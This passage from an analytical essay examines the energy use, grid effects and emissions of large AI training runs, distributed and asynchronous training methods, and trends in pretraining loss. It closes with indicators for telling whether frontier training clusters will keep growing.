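Grid operators have also started to reward flexibility. Latitude Media's *The long term grid impacts of data center flexibility* reports that PJM's board approved a framework that lets a data center bring its own new power plants, or connect sooner if it accepts early cutbacks. The article also lists unsolved problems, including customers who expect constant service and how a utility would enforce a promise to disconnect.

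### Emissions and location

A run's emissions are its energy multiplied by the carbon intensity of its electricity, the amount of carbon dioxide released per kilowatt-hour. Intensity varies so much between places that location can outweigh the extra computation:

2.4 TWh × 400 grams per kWh = 960,000 tonnes

3.6 TWh × 100 grams per kWh = 360,000 tonnes

The first figure is typical of electricity from natural gas, and the second of a grid with mostly low-carbon power. A run that needs 1.5 times the energy causes the same emissions if its electricity produces a third less carbon per kilowatt-hour. But spreading training out doesn't guarantee cleaner power. Epoch AI's 23 hypothetical sites would all be next to gas plants, and gas plants that seldom run are often less efficient.

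Wiesner and colleagues tested whether a training run could move between regions to use clean power. Wind and solar farms sometimes produce more than the grid can absorb and must cut their output, which is called curtailment. Their system trained only in regions where the plants that would respond to extra demand released less than 100 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, which the researchers took as a sign of curtailment. When several regions qualified, their sites trained in parallel and averaged their models, and training paused when none did.

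The run moved between California, Texas and South Australia and drew 97% of its energy during such periods. It used 37.7 kilowatt-hours, 5% more than the single-site run, but its estimated emissions were 5–12% of those from training in a single region. It took 14.6 hours, compared with 17.8 on one site, and the models predicted text about equally well.

This result is unlikely to carry over to a frontier run. The researchers chose regions with frequent curtailment and replayed past grid data, and their twelve GPUs were not necessarily in those regions. Twelve GPUs also have no noticeable effect on a grid, but a gigawatt of new demand could absorb the surplus and force a gas plant to start. California curtailed 3.4 TWh of wind and solar power in all of 2024, and a single 2.4 TWh run would need 70% as much in 100 days.

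Waiting for clean power also leaves expensive chips unused. According to the published timeline, the three sites were active for only about half of the run. At the IEA's price of $40–50 billion per gigawatt, a one-gigawatt data center costs $8–10 billion a year if its owner spreads the cost over five years. Its electricity would cost about $0.5 billion a year at an illustrative $60 per megawatt-hour, so even free electricity wouldn't make up for leaving the chips idle half the time. The owner would more likely use them for another job, which would run on the dirtier power that the training run had avoided.

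Brief cutbacks avoid this problem, and their long-term effect on emissions may be larger. In a study described by Latitude Media, Martin Ross and Jackson Ewing modeled the American grid over the next decade. Disconnecting data centers during the most expensive 1–2% of hours would cut new gas capacity by up to 15%, or about 12 gigawatts. If half of data centers' demand were flexible, utilities would avoid building nearly half of the new gas plants. Ross acknowledges that emissions could rise at first, because flexible data centers might make more use of existing fossil-fuel plants.

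### Power swings

Synchronous training makes a cluster's power demand rise and fall with every step. The chips draw close to their maximum power while they compute, and much less while they wait for the combined gradient. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) puts the busy phase at 55–80% of each cycle. Large clusters' power demand may fall by 80–95% within a fraction of a second, every few seconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026). The drop is much smaller when chips do other work while gradients are being exchanged. Answering users' requests doesn't create similar patterns, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026).

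The rhythm of the power swings can be more dangerous than their size. Power lines and turbines have natural frequencies, and repeated pushes at the right moment build up an oscillation. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a study from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that the swings of a large training job were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. That range overlaps with the frequencies at which long transmission lines can oscillate, below 1 cycle per second, and those of neighboring power plants, 1 to 2.5 cycles per second.

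In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida set off an oscillation in the power grid that stopped only when operators disconnected the plant. The plant's output was swinging by about 200 megawatts. A one-gigawatt training cluster's power draw could swing by several times as much.

Utilities already see this pattern. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that a year of measurements by Dominion, a utility in Virginia, showed a cycle repeating about every 2.5 seconds, which engineers at first mistook for a grid fault. Another oscillation, in a part of Dominion's grid with many data centers, came from backup power units, so splitting up training runs would not remove every problem of this kind.

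Operators can smooth the swings in power, but this uses extra energy. Meta fills the gaps between useful calculations with pointless ones, which can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU. Ardestani and colleagues report that this removed the swings and slowed training by less than 3%. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a setting that keeps each GPU at or above 90% of its maximum power raised energy use by 10.5%. That would add 0.25 TWh to the 2.4 TWh run. Batteries in the racks waste far less energy but cost more to install.

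### Do separate learners smooth the swings?

Splitting a synchronous run makes the swing at each site smaller but leaves the total the same, because every site waits for the same gradient. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, describe how this weakens a benefit that grid planners rely on, namely that the ups and downs of different users partly cancel. If *N* sites each have swings of size *a*, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the size of the total swing is:

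total swing = *a* × √(*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ))

For eight perfectly correlated sites (ρ = 1), this comes to 8*a*. If the sites are independent (ρ = 0), it falls by 65%, to 2.8*a*. At ρ = 0.5, it falls by only 25%, to 6*a*.

Grid operators could also miss a synchronized swing, because their alarms usually check each substation separately. Every reading can be within its limit while the combined swing is dangerous. Chaudhary and colleagues propose an index of how closely readings at several substations move together, and it worked on a simulated grid with three AI data centers.

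Sites can still be synchronized under low-communication training. In the original DiLoCo, power drops at every site at once when the learners pause to exchange updates, though only once per round. Streaming DiLoCo removes that pause, but its learners still train in sync. With Decoupled DiLoCo, power swings at different sites should coincide only by chance.

An operator could also stagger them deliberately. If two sites each have one cycle per second, starting one half a second later makes their swings partly cancel. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) compared ways of starting separate training jobs that shared a power supply. Starting them at random moments rather than together reduced the typical variation from 0.93 to 0.55 megawatts, and choosing the moments carefully reduced it to 0.49, so random timing provided most of the benefit. Jobs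 with different cycle lengths drift in and out of step, so fixed delays can't cancel all the variation.

Independent jobs might also synchronize unintentionally. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) examines one possible cause, a shared power limit that slows several jobs when their combined demand gets too high. Learners at distant sites would not share such a limit, so they would be less likely to synchronize this way than separate jobs on one campus.

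Separate learners may help most when training stops unexpectedly. If a synchronous one-gigawatt run fails, most of its demand disappears at once. With eight independent learners, a failure removes at most 125 megawatts. Power demand still swings with the training steps at each site, so each would need batteries or dummy work to protect the local grid. The evidence that separate learners smooth total demand comes from statistics and from tests on separate jobs, so power measurements from a real multi-site run would be valuable. Choukse and colleagues call for less synchronous training methods to reduce power swings, but note that such methods can make models less accurate.

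### Training's share of data center electricity

Data centers worldwide used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, according to figures that Chaudhary and colleagues cite. A 2.4 TWh training run would be 0.6% of that, and a 3.6 TWh run 0.9%. The largest known run, at just over 100 megawatts, would use about 0.24 TWh in 100 days, or 0.06%. The IEA expects data centers to use about 1,000 TWh by 2030, and the 3.6 TWh run would be less than 0.4% of that.

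The share of all training runs together is harder to estimate, but the available figures give a rough upper limit. Norris and colleagues cite projections that AI will account for 50–70% of data center demand by 2030. At the three developers Ostrovsky examined, final training runs took less than a quarter of the computing for research and development. If AI companies did nothing but research, and energy use followed computing, final runs would use at most:

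70% × 25% ≈ 18% of data center electricity

If half of AI computing served users instead, the limit would be about 9%. If every run then needed 1.5 times the energy, total data center electricity would rise by about 4%. Three developers are a small sample, and final runs may take a different share in 2030, so these numbers are only rough estimates.

Low-communication training makes only the final training runs easier to move, because most other AI computing can be spread out without a new algorithm. Those final runs account for a minority of AI's electricity use.

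### Would easier access to power raise total use?

A training method that uses the same energy per run can still raise total energy use if it lets companies do more training. Economists call it a rebound effect when greater efficiency leads people to use more of something, and removing a bottleneck can have a similar result. Epoch AI quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying the company would probably "build out bigger clusters than we currently can" if it could get the energy.

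Meta's engineering decisions fit that statement. Ardestani and colleagues write that power has become a tighter limit than chip supply, and that they aim to get as much computing as possible from a fixed amount of power. In their plan for a 150-megawatt data center, lowering each GPU's power limit from 1,200 to 960 watts made room for 86,000 GPUs instead of 74,000. Switching from H100s to GB200s nearly doubled the site's computing. In both cases, Meta used the higher efficiency to do more computing with the same power. This is good evidence of how one company behaves when power is scarce, but it doesn't measure how much more the industry would build if power were easier to get.

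If data centers filled all 76 gigawatts of the spare capacity that Norris and colleagues found, and ran at all times except during the cutbacks, they would use about 660 TWh a year, 60% more than all the world's data centers used in 2024. The existing grid might be able to supply that much electricity, but power plants would have to burn more fuel or generate more clean electricity.

Other shortages limit the rebound for now, especially of memory, which caps the number of AI servers companies can buy. If companies would have found power for all those servers anyway, splitting up training runs would change only where the servers operate. If some servers would otherwise have waited for a grid connection, total energy use would rise.

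Getting power sooner could affect total energy use more than any loss of efficiency. If splitting a one-gigawatt project into smaller sites let it start two years earlier, it would use an extra 11 to 14 TWh in that time, running at 60–80% of capacity. That is roughly ten times the 1.2 TWh added to one training run by needing 1.5 times as much compute.

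## Does the frontier still need ever larger training clusters?

A company that finds more power may not want to use it for a single larger training run. Glenn Lockwood's *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (May 2026) argues that frontier AI no longer requires larger clusters. Lockwood worked on the design of giant AI training clusters at Microsoft until sometime in 2025, and now studies how AI systems are used at VAST, a data storage company. Neither job gives him an obvious motive to downplay the need for big clusters, since storage companies sell to those too. He describes his argument as part fact, part extrapolation and part opinion.

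### The case for a peak

Lockwood's argument starts with one model. After GPT-4's success in 2023, Microsoft spent billions of dollars on a much larger supercomputer to train its successor, and OpenAI released a huge new model in February 2025. Lockwood doesn't name it, but the dates match GPT-4.5. OpenAI announced the model's withdrawal in April and shut it off in July. Lockwood, who spent that year at Microsoft supporting the training of a very large model, concludes that "the juice is not worth the squeeze."

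Training GPT-4.5 was hard because the GPUs, network cards and packaging were new and produced errors nobody had seen before. Specialists had to watch the run around the clock, and the chips cost money even when they weren't working. The finished model was also expensive to run, costing 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. If GPT-4o ran on one server with eight GPUs, and price was proportional to the number of GPUs, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 120 GPUs to answer a single request.

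Meanwhile, OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before answering. Lockwood infers that it was trained on an older, smaller cluster, since it was released close in time to GPT-4.5, Microsoft had mentioned only one giant machine, and OpenAI never talked about how hard the model was to train. Users liked it much better than GPT-4.5.

He also looked at data from a couple of dozen recent production runs. Most trained medium-sized models on medium-sized clusters, for hours or days instead of weeks or months.

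Lockwood thinks companies are still building giant sites mostly because of sunk cost. Microsoft bought the land for Fairwater Wisconsin in mid-2023, when GPT-4 was new, and researchers found better ways to improve models during construction. He thinks the sites will be useful for training but doubts that companies can justify an even larger generation of sites after these.

### GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models

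OpenAI hasn't published what GPT-4.5 cost to train, so the best public clue is the price it charged to use the model. The 15-fold price ratio is for output text, and the ratio for input text was 30. Price is only a loose guide to hardware, because it also depends on how many requests share a server and how much profit OpenAI wanted. Lockwood estimates that the model needed 120 H100s, or 15 servers, with 9.6 terabytes of memory in total. A single rack of 72 newer GB200s has about 13 terabytes, so the model would now fit in one rack.

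OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-4.5 as completely as he suggests. It removed the model from its service for software developers, but subscribers to the most expensive ChatGPT plan could still choose it after July. That is easier to explain if the model was too expensive for most uses than if it was no good. OpenAI also needed several clusters to train it.

The point about reasoning models is stronger. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models, predicted text about equally well after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. But a reasoning model starts as a pretrained model, so reinforcement learning, which takes less compute, still depends on compute-heavy pretraining.

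Reinforcement learning also used little compute partly because companies had done so little of it. A forum post, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, estimates that reinforcement learning compute had almost caught up with pretraining compute for Grok 4, and possibly for GPT-5. If reinforcement learning starts at a tenth of pretraining's compute and grows tenfold, total training compute less than doubles, from 1.1 to 2 times the pretraining compute. Another tenfold increase would raise the total to 11 times. The post predicts that this catching up will produce a one-time burst of progress, after which reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

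### Short runs and sunk costs

Lockwood's sample of production runs is probably weak evidence about the frontier. He doesn't say who trained the models or how large they were, and a company may do dozens of short runs for every large one. Outside estimates usually put the largest runs at three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

Short runs can also require larger clusters. In his example, a model that takes a month to train on 10,000 GPUs takes three days on 100,000. He sees advantages in this, since engineers avoid weeks of night shifts and a run that goes wrong wastes days instead of months. But the company needs ten times as many chips in one coherent cluster, at least for those three days. The critical batch size also limits this speedup.

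Sunk cost explains Fairwater Wisconsin better than it explains the largest site. Workers began clearing land for Colossus 2 around the time GPT-4.5 came out. OpenAI leased its Ohio campus in August 2026, long after it had seen the results of GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models. These companies evidently still wanted very large sites, though not necessarily for training.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

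Lockwood wrote that the scaling laws which predicted GPT-4's success had since failed. In November, OpenAI published data that allow a partial check. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress that developers could use to set common safety standards, and disclosed OpenAI's own record. (Jakub Pachocki is the company's chief scientist.) The measure is:

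log-perplexity = −(average of ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower number is better. OpenAI tested all its models on the same sample of its own code. The table uses figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last column converts each into the typical probability of the correct token.

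| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began making breakthroughs in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to data on pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

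The exact ratio is uncertain because the fit uses fewer than 15 models, only some of which came after the break. METR now gives a range of roughly four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI concedes the test sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the early part of the record but wouldn't by itself produce a break in 2026.

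The evidence supports part of Lockwood's history. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. The exception was GPT-4.5, which scored about as well as GPT-5.5, a model from 2026. GPT-4.5's giant training run therefore made it better at predicting text, as expected from the scaling laws. OpenAI's standard models took about another year to reach the same level.

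The slowdown in pretraining that Lockwood saw was real, but it ended with GPT-5.3, before he gave his talk. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, argues instead that pretraining only seemed to stall because reinforcement learning was getting most of the attention.

### Larger runs or better methods?

A faster fall in loss could come from larger runs, better methods or both. OpenAI's chart doesn't show which, because it plots loss against time and leaves out training compute. Raschka would like to see the same plot with compute on the horizontal axis.

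Ordinary growth in compute provides a rough yardstick. In the experiments by Charles and colleagues, loss was proportional to *N*^−0.0953, and compute grew with the square of *N*, so loss was proportional to compute to the power of −0.048. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, a model that starts at GPT-4's level should improve by:

0.91 × (1 − 4.2^−0.048) ≈ 0.06 a year

OpenAI's loss fell about a third as fast as the yardstick before 2026, and more than twice as fast afterward. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76, around three and a half years later, it fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, a little slower than the yardstick. Over the whole period, OpenAI's progress therefore looks more like delayed scaling than faster scaling. However, the yardstick's exponent comes from small models trained on general text, so it may not hold for large models predicting code.

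gw reaches a similar conclusion from public statements. OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then the company also had far more chips than it had been using for pretraining. It could fix its problems, apply the accumulated research and scale up quickly within a few months.

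Anthropic's data give this explanation some support. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, includes the company's own loss curve. That curve also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR attributes part of the difference to OpenAI's flat record before 2026. If a new method had spread through the whole industry, both curves should have bent sharply. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

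Larger training runs could account for the whole improvement since GPT-4. By the same measure, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 40 times as much compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that a one-gigawatt site could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷, or 150 times as much.

Better methods could also account for it. The coding company Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about 50 times less compute, according to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). The run used roughly half of GPT-3's compute and cost about $0.5 million. The gain came from tens of changes to the model, optimizer, training objective and data, and ranged from about 21-fold on mathematics papers to 127-fold on solutions to math problems.

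Public research suggests that pretraining has become more efficient mostly because of better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the best public recipes and text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, 50 million times less than Grok 4, so the relative contributions of data and recipes could be quite different at the frontier.

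More efficient training doesn't necessarily make companies want smaller runs. After matching DeepSeek, Magic spent about $4 million scaling the same recipe up tenfold, and the model's bits per byte fell by another 4% on private code and 9% on math solutions. A company that only wants to match last year's model can use a smaller cluster, but one racing its competitors will probably use the better method on the largest cluster it has.

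Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. METR found no matching break in 2026 in two broad capability indexes. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, which loss doesn't measure. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that if their pretraining loss stayed the same, open reasoning models would gain capability 52% as fast as the best open models actually did, with a range of 35% to 75%. So roughly half of the progress came without better pretraining, at least among open models.

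### The 2026 frontier runs

Almost nothing is public about the size of these runs. Meta has named Prometheus as the site for its Muse Wonder models but has not given a chip count, and the largest run with a published power estimate drew just over 100 megawatts. The timing of OpenAI's runs is a weak clue to their size. gw guesses that five to six months separated Spud from the pretraining behind GPT-6.2, which is enough time for one run of three to four months or several overlapping runs of increasing size.

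Even a list of sites wouldn't show how large each training run is, because several companies can share one site, as they do at Colossus 2.

### Why reinforcement learning can spread out

In reinforcement learning, copies of the model attempt tasks, such as proving a theorem or fixing a program. Software scores each attempt, for example by running the program. A training cluster then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in successful attempts more likely, and sends the new parameters back to the copies.

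The copies of the model that attempt tasks don't need to communicate with each other. Each needs only a task and a recent version of the parameters, and it returns text and scores. The parameters of a one-trillion-parameter model, at 16 bits each, total 16 terabits and would take about 11 minutes to send over a 25 Gbps link like the one Core Automation used. Sending back a hundred million tokens of attempts, at 8 bytes for each token and its probability, would take about a quarter of a second. In synchronous pretraining, the same link would have to carry a full gradient every few seconds.

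If the training cluster waits for every attempt to finish, and the copies then wait for new parameters, much of the hardware is idle. Long tasks make this worse, because one slow attempt can hold up a whole batch. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the copies produce attempts for the next update while the training cluster computes the current one, using parameters that are one or more updates old.

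The model then learns from attempts that its current version might not have made. The usual remedy is to weight each token by a ratio:

ratio = probability under the current parameters / probability under the parameters that produced it

If the older version gave a token a 20% chance and the current one gives it 25%, the ratio is 1.25. Very large ratios can ruin an update, so the software limits them. The older the parameters, the more often the ratio reaches the limit and the less the model learns from each attempt.

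### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, tried asynchronous reinforcement learning over the internet in 2025. Its model, INTELLECT-2, had 32 billion parameters and started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One central cluster made all the updates to the model, while outside contributors' machines ran it on math and coding problems.

Relay servers sent each new version of the parameters to the contributors. At 16 bits per parameter, a version is 64 gigabytes, and sending it took about 14 minutes, or 0.6 Gbps. The contributors therefore worked with parameters two updates old. In smaller tests, Prime Intellect found that even a delay of four updates did no visible harm compared with synchronous training.

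Contributors could have cheated by running a smaller, cheaper model, so other machines checked samples of their work. A company that owns all its machines could skip these checks.

INTELLECT-2 did slightly better than QwQ-32B on math and coding tests and slightly worse at following instructions. Alibaba had already trained QwQ-32B extensively with reinforcement learning, so there was little left to gain. The run is good evidence that the system works over slow links, but we can't infer much from it about how much a frontier model would learn this way.

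A frontier developer would still need some chips close together. Each copy of a very large model may fill a rack, and the chips that compute the updates exchange gradients, as in pretraining. If, for illustration, reinforcement learning took half of a run's chip time and attempting tasks took three-quarters of that, about 38% of the work could be done almost anywhere. The other 62% would still need a coherent cluster or a low-communication method.

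### How companies divide their computing

Most of a developer's computing goes to work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which about $5 billion was for research and development and $2 billion for serving users. Ostrovsky found that final training runs take less than a quarter of research and development computing. Together, these figures imply the following split.

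| Use | OpenAI's spending in 2024 | Which chips have to be close together |
|---|---|---|
| Serving users | About $2 billion | Those holding one copy of the model |
| Experiments and unreleased models | At least $3.75 billion | Those in one experiment |
| Final training runs | At most $1.25 billion | All in pretraining, fewer in reinforcement learning |

If reinforcement learning took half of the compute in the last row, pretraining the final models would account for no more than 9% of the total. OpenAI did much less reinforcement learning than that in 2024, so pretraining's share was probably closer to the full 18%. Most of a company's computing can therefore grow without a larger coherent cluster.

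However, annual averages don't show how large a cluster a single run needs. If 9% of a year's computing went into a single three-month run, that run would occupy 36% of the company's chips while it lasted. A developer that uses little of its annual computing for pretraining may still need a very large cluster for part of the year.

### Why runs can't keep getting longer

Companies could also train larger models by running the same cluster for longer. Epoch AI found that longer runs had contributed a factor of 1.5 a year to the growth of training compute. Runs can't keep getting longer for long, because a company that starts a run earlier is stuck with older chips and methods.

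A simple model shows where the limit lies. Suppose a company wants to release a model on a fixed date and can't change its chips or methods once training starts. A run that lasts *T* years has to begin *T* years before that date. If chips, cluster size and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g* per year, then:

effective compute is proportional to *T* × *e*^(−*gT*)

This is largest when *T* = 1/*g*. The number of chips in frontier runs has grown 1.7-fold a year and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. For methods, Magic cites a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency between Moonshot's models Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, which came out about a year apart. That gives:

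*g* = ln 1.7 + ln 1.4 + ln 2.5 ≈ 1.78

*T* = 1 / 1.78 ≈ 0.56 years, or 6.7 months

which is close to the six months that developers rarely exceed. If methods improved tenfold a year, the best length would fall to less than four months. Faster research therefore makes long runs less attractive. In practice the limit is softer, since a company can add chips partway through a run or continue training an existing model.

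Once runs stop getting longer, further growth in training compute has to come from more chips or better ones. To keep compute growing at the old rate, the number of chips per run would have to grow about 2.6-fold a year (1.7 × 1.5) instead of 1.7-fold. With each chip also getting 1.4 times faster a year, the largest training cluster's computing capacity would need to grow about 3.6-fold a year. The record for a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year.

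Clusters could grow at that pace for roughly two years without a larger site, because Colossus 2 has about 12 times the computing capacity of the 100-megawatt run. If developers kept to the old trend from August 2026, they would outgrow a site of that size in the second half of 2028 and would then need a larger campus or several linked together.

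## What evidence would tell a peak from continued growth?

At their previous rate of growth, training runs would outgrow today's largest site in 2028. Developers would then need larger campuses, links between campuses, or a way to manage with smaller runs. Outsiders may not learn which option a developer chose until much later, because a campus takes 15 to 29 months to reach a gigawatt and the developer may never publish where it trained a model.

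### Four ways the next two years could go

Companies could keep building larger single sites, stop enlarging sites and link several into one training cluster, or leave training clusters at their present size and use new chips to run experiments and serve users. Or the whole industry could buy fewer chips.

Telling a peak from continued growth requires at least three figures: the capacity of the largest site, the compute used in the largest training run, and chip sales. Site capacity alone is poor evidence that training clusters are growing, because a record-breaking campus may only run models for users.

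The largest site has about 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database of models, reported on December 2 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had the highest estimated training compute, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest run would reach about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2027 and 2.7 × 10²⁸ by the end of 2028. Stargate New Mexico, the largest site due by the end of 2028, could do about 3.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months at 40% utilization, so the 2028 run would need most of that.

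Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total capacity has grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The total can't grow faster than the additions to it for long, so its growth should slow toward 2.5-fold a year even if sales keep growing at their current rate.

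The total's growth also slows only gradually when chip sales stop growing. If both were growing 2.5-fold a year and sales then leveled off, the total would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year (1 + ln 2.5) and 1.5-fold in the second. Chip sales are therefore the better early sign of a slowdown.

| Outcome | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Single sites keep growing | Cedar Rapids is running; Wisconsin and New Mexico are on schedule | Record of about 5 million H100-equivalents; one run needs most of a site |
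| Sites level off, linked sites form larger clusters | Owners shrink or delay the largest campuses but keep buying chips; a developer names the distant sites that trained a model | Record still near 2.3 million; one run is too large for any single site |
| Clusters level off, total compute grows | Largest run still near 10²⁷ FLOP; chip sales grow about 2.5-fold a year | Largest run still below 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP; chip sales keep growing |
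| Total compute slows | Chip sales grow less than 1.5-fold a year | Sales are flat or falling; several companies cancel phases |

The thresholds are judgments, and real events could mix the rows. A company might open a five-million campus and also link it to another.

The size of the largest campus at the end of 2027 will be weak evidence of what companies want by then, because they have already started every campus that could hold that record. Even at Colossus 2's pace, a campus begun today would not reach a gigawatt until March 2028. The record at the end of 2028 could reflect later decisions, since at that pace a company could start a campus as late as September 2027 and have a gigawatt running in time.

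### The trend test

Epoch AI's fitted line offers a more exact test. It starts at about 93,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and grows 3.3-fold a year, so for January 1, 2028, which is 3.39 years later, it gives:

93,000 × 3.3^3.39 ≈ 5.3 million H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's own table, which uses unrounded numbers, gives 5.2 million, with a 90% prediction interval of 3.6 to 7.6 million. If sites keep following the same line with the same scatter, nine in ten new records should fall inside that interval. The next table compares the line with the largest site Epoch AI projected in June and with its latest figures, in millions of H100-equivalents.

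| Date | Fitted line | 90% interval | June projection | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early December 2026 | 1.4 | 1.1–1.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| July 2027 | 2.9 | 2.1–4.0 | 1.1 | 1.5–2.1 |
| January 2028 | 5.2 | 3.6–7.6 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| April 2028 | 7.0 | 4.7–10 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

Today the record is slightly above the line. The June projection for January 2028 was 29% below the line but just inside the interval. Later revisions for Hyperion and Cedar Rapids lowered the expected record to 2.3 million, which is 56% below the line and well outside the interval.

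Epoch AI does not define a break in the trend, but its error ranges suggest a rule. A record above 3.6 million would fit the trend, one between 2.8 and 3.6 million would be inconclusive, and one below 2.8 million would be a break. The upper threshold is the bottom of the interval, 31% under the trend line. The lower threshold allows for the capacity estimate being too low by a factor of 1.3, since 3.6 million divided by 1.3 is about 2.8 million. Allowing for an error of three months in the opening date gives nearly the same threshold, because the bottom of the interval is at 2.7 million in early October 2027.

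Under this rule, the trend will break unless a company builds faster than Epoch AI expects. Even at 2.3-fold growth a year, the slow end of Epoch AI's simulations, the line would rise from its June 2026 level to about 3 million.

The projection could still be wrong. A single revision in November raised the estimate for Colossus 2 by about a third, and SpaceXAI builds quickly. But to reach the interval, the largest site would need 57% more capacity than currently projected.

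Growth can fall below its past trend without reaching a peak. If Stargate New Mexico opens on schedule with 5.1 million H100-equivalents, the record will have grown about 1.8-fold a year from now until the end of 2028. That is much slower than the earlier trend of 3.3-fold a year, which would put the record at 17 million by then, but the record would still more than triple in two years.

### Why a quiet 2027 would prove little

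Epoch AI's June schedule already included a long period without a new record. After Colossus 2, the next record was due in October 2027 from Google's Goodnight campus, with 2 million H100-equivalents, and another was due a month later from Cedar Rapids. If Colossus 2 stayed at its present size, the record would fall below the interval in March 2027 even if every builder finished on time.

The record for the largest site rises in steps. Epoch AI fitted its trend line only to dates when a site set a new record, so the line runs along the tops of the steps. After a year with no new record, the largest site would be 70% below a line that grows 3.3-fold a year, and the opening of a larger site could close that gap in a day. The longest wait between records in the data so far was five and a half months, from September 2024 to February 2025.

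The record is therefore about equally likely to stay flat through the summer of 2027 whether companies want ever larger sites or have lost interest. Construction progress at the sites in Wisconsin and New Mexico is better evidence during those months.

### Which other signs are worth watching

The value of a sign depends on how much more likely it is under one outcome than under another:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign under A / chance of the sign under B)

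Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of companies that plan to train across sites order long-distance links, and so do 60% of companies that only want to move data around. An order then multiplies the odds that a company plans to train across sites by 1.5. Now suppose that 20% of companies that train across distant sites say so, and 1% of companies that don't are wrongly reported as doing it. A report then multiplies the odds by 20, while no report multiplies them by about 0.8.

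| Rank | Sign | Main evidence for | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A developer names the sites that trained a frontier model and the distance between them | Linked clusters | Few, if the description is detailed |
| 2 | The largest run's share of the largest site changes | Linked clusters if far above 100%, level clusters if it keeps falling | Missing or poor estimates |
| 3 | A frontier developer uses a low-communication method | Linked clusters | Protection against failures on one campus |
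| 4 | Owners cancel phases of large campuses | Slower total growth, or sites leveling off | Local opposition, or a move to another site |
| 5 | Companies order long-distance links | Linked clusters | User traffic, backups, reinforcement learning |

Disclosure is the best evidence, but it is rare. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) names Gemini 1.5 as another model trained in several data centers, but the distances between them are again not public.

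The second sign is something outsiders can calculate:

share = training compute / (H100-equivalents × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.9 million seconds)

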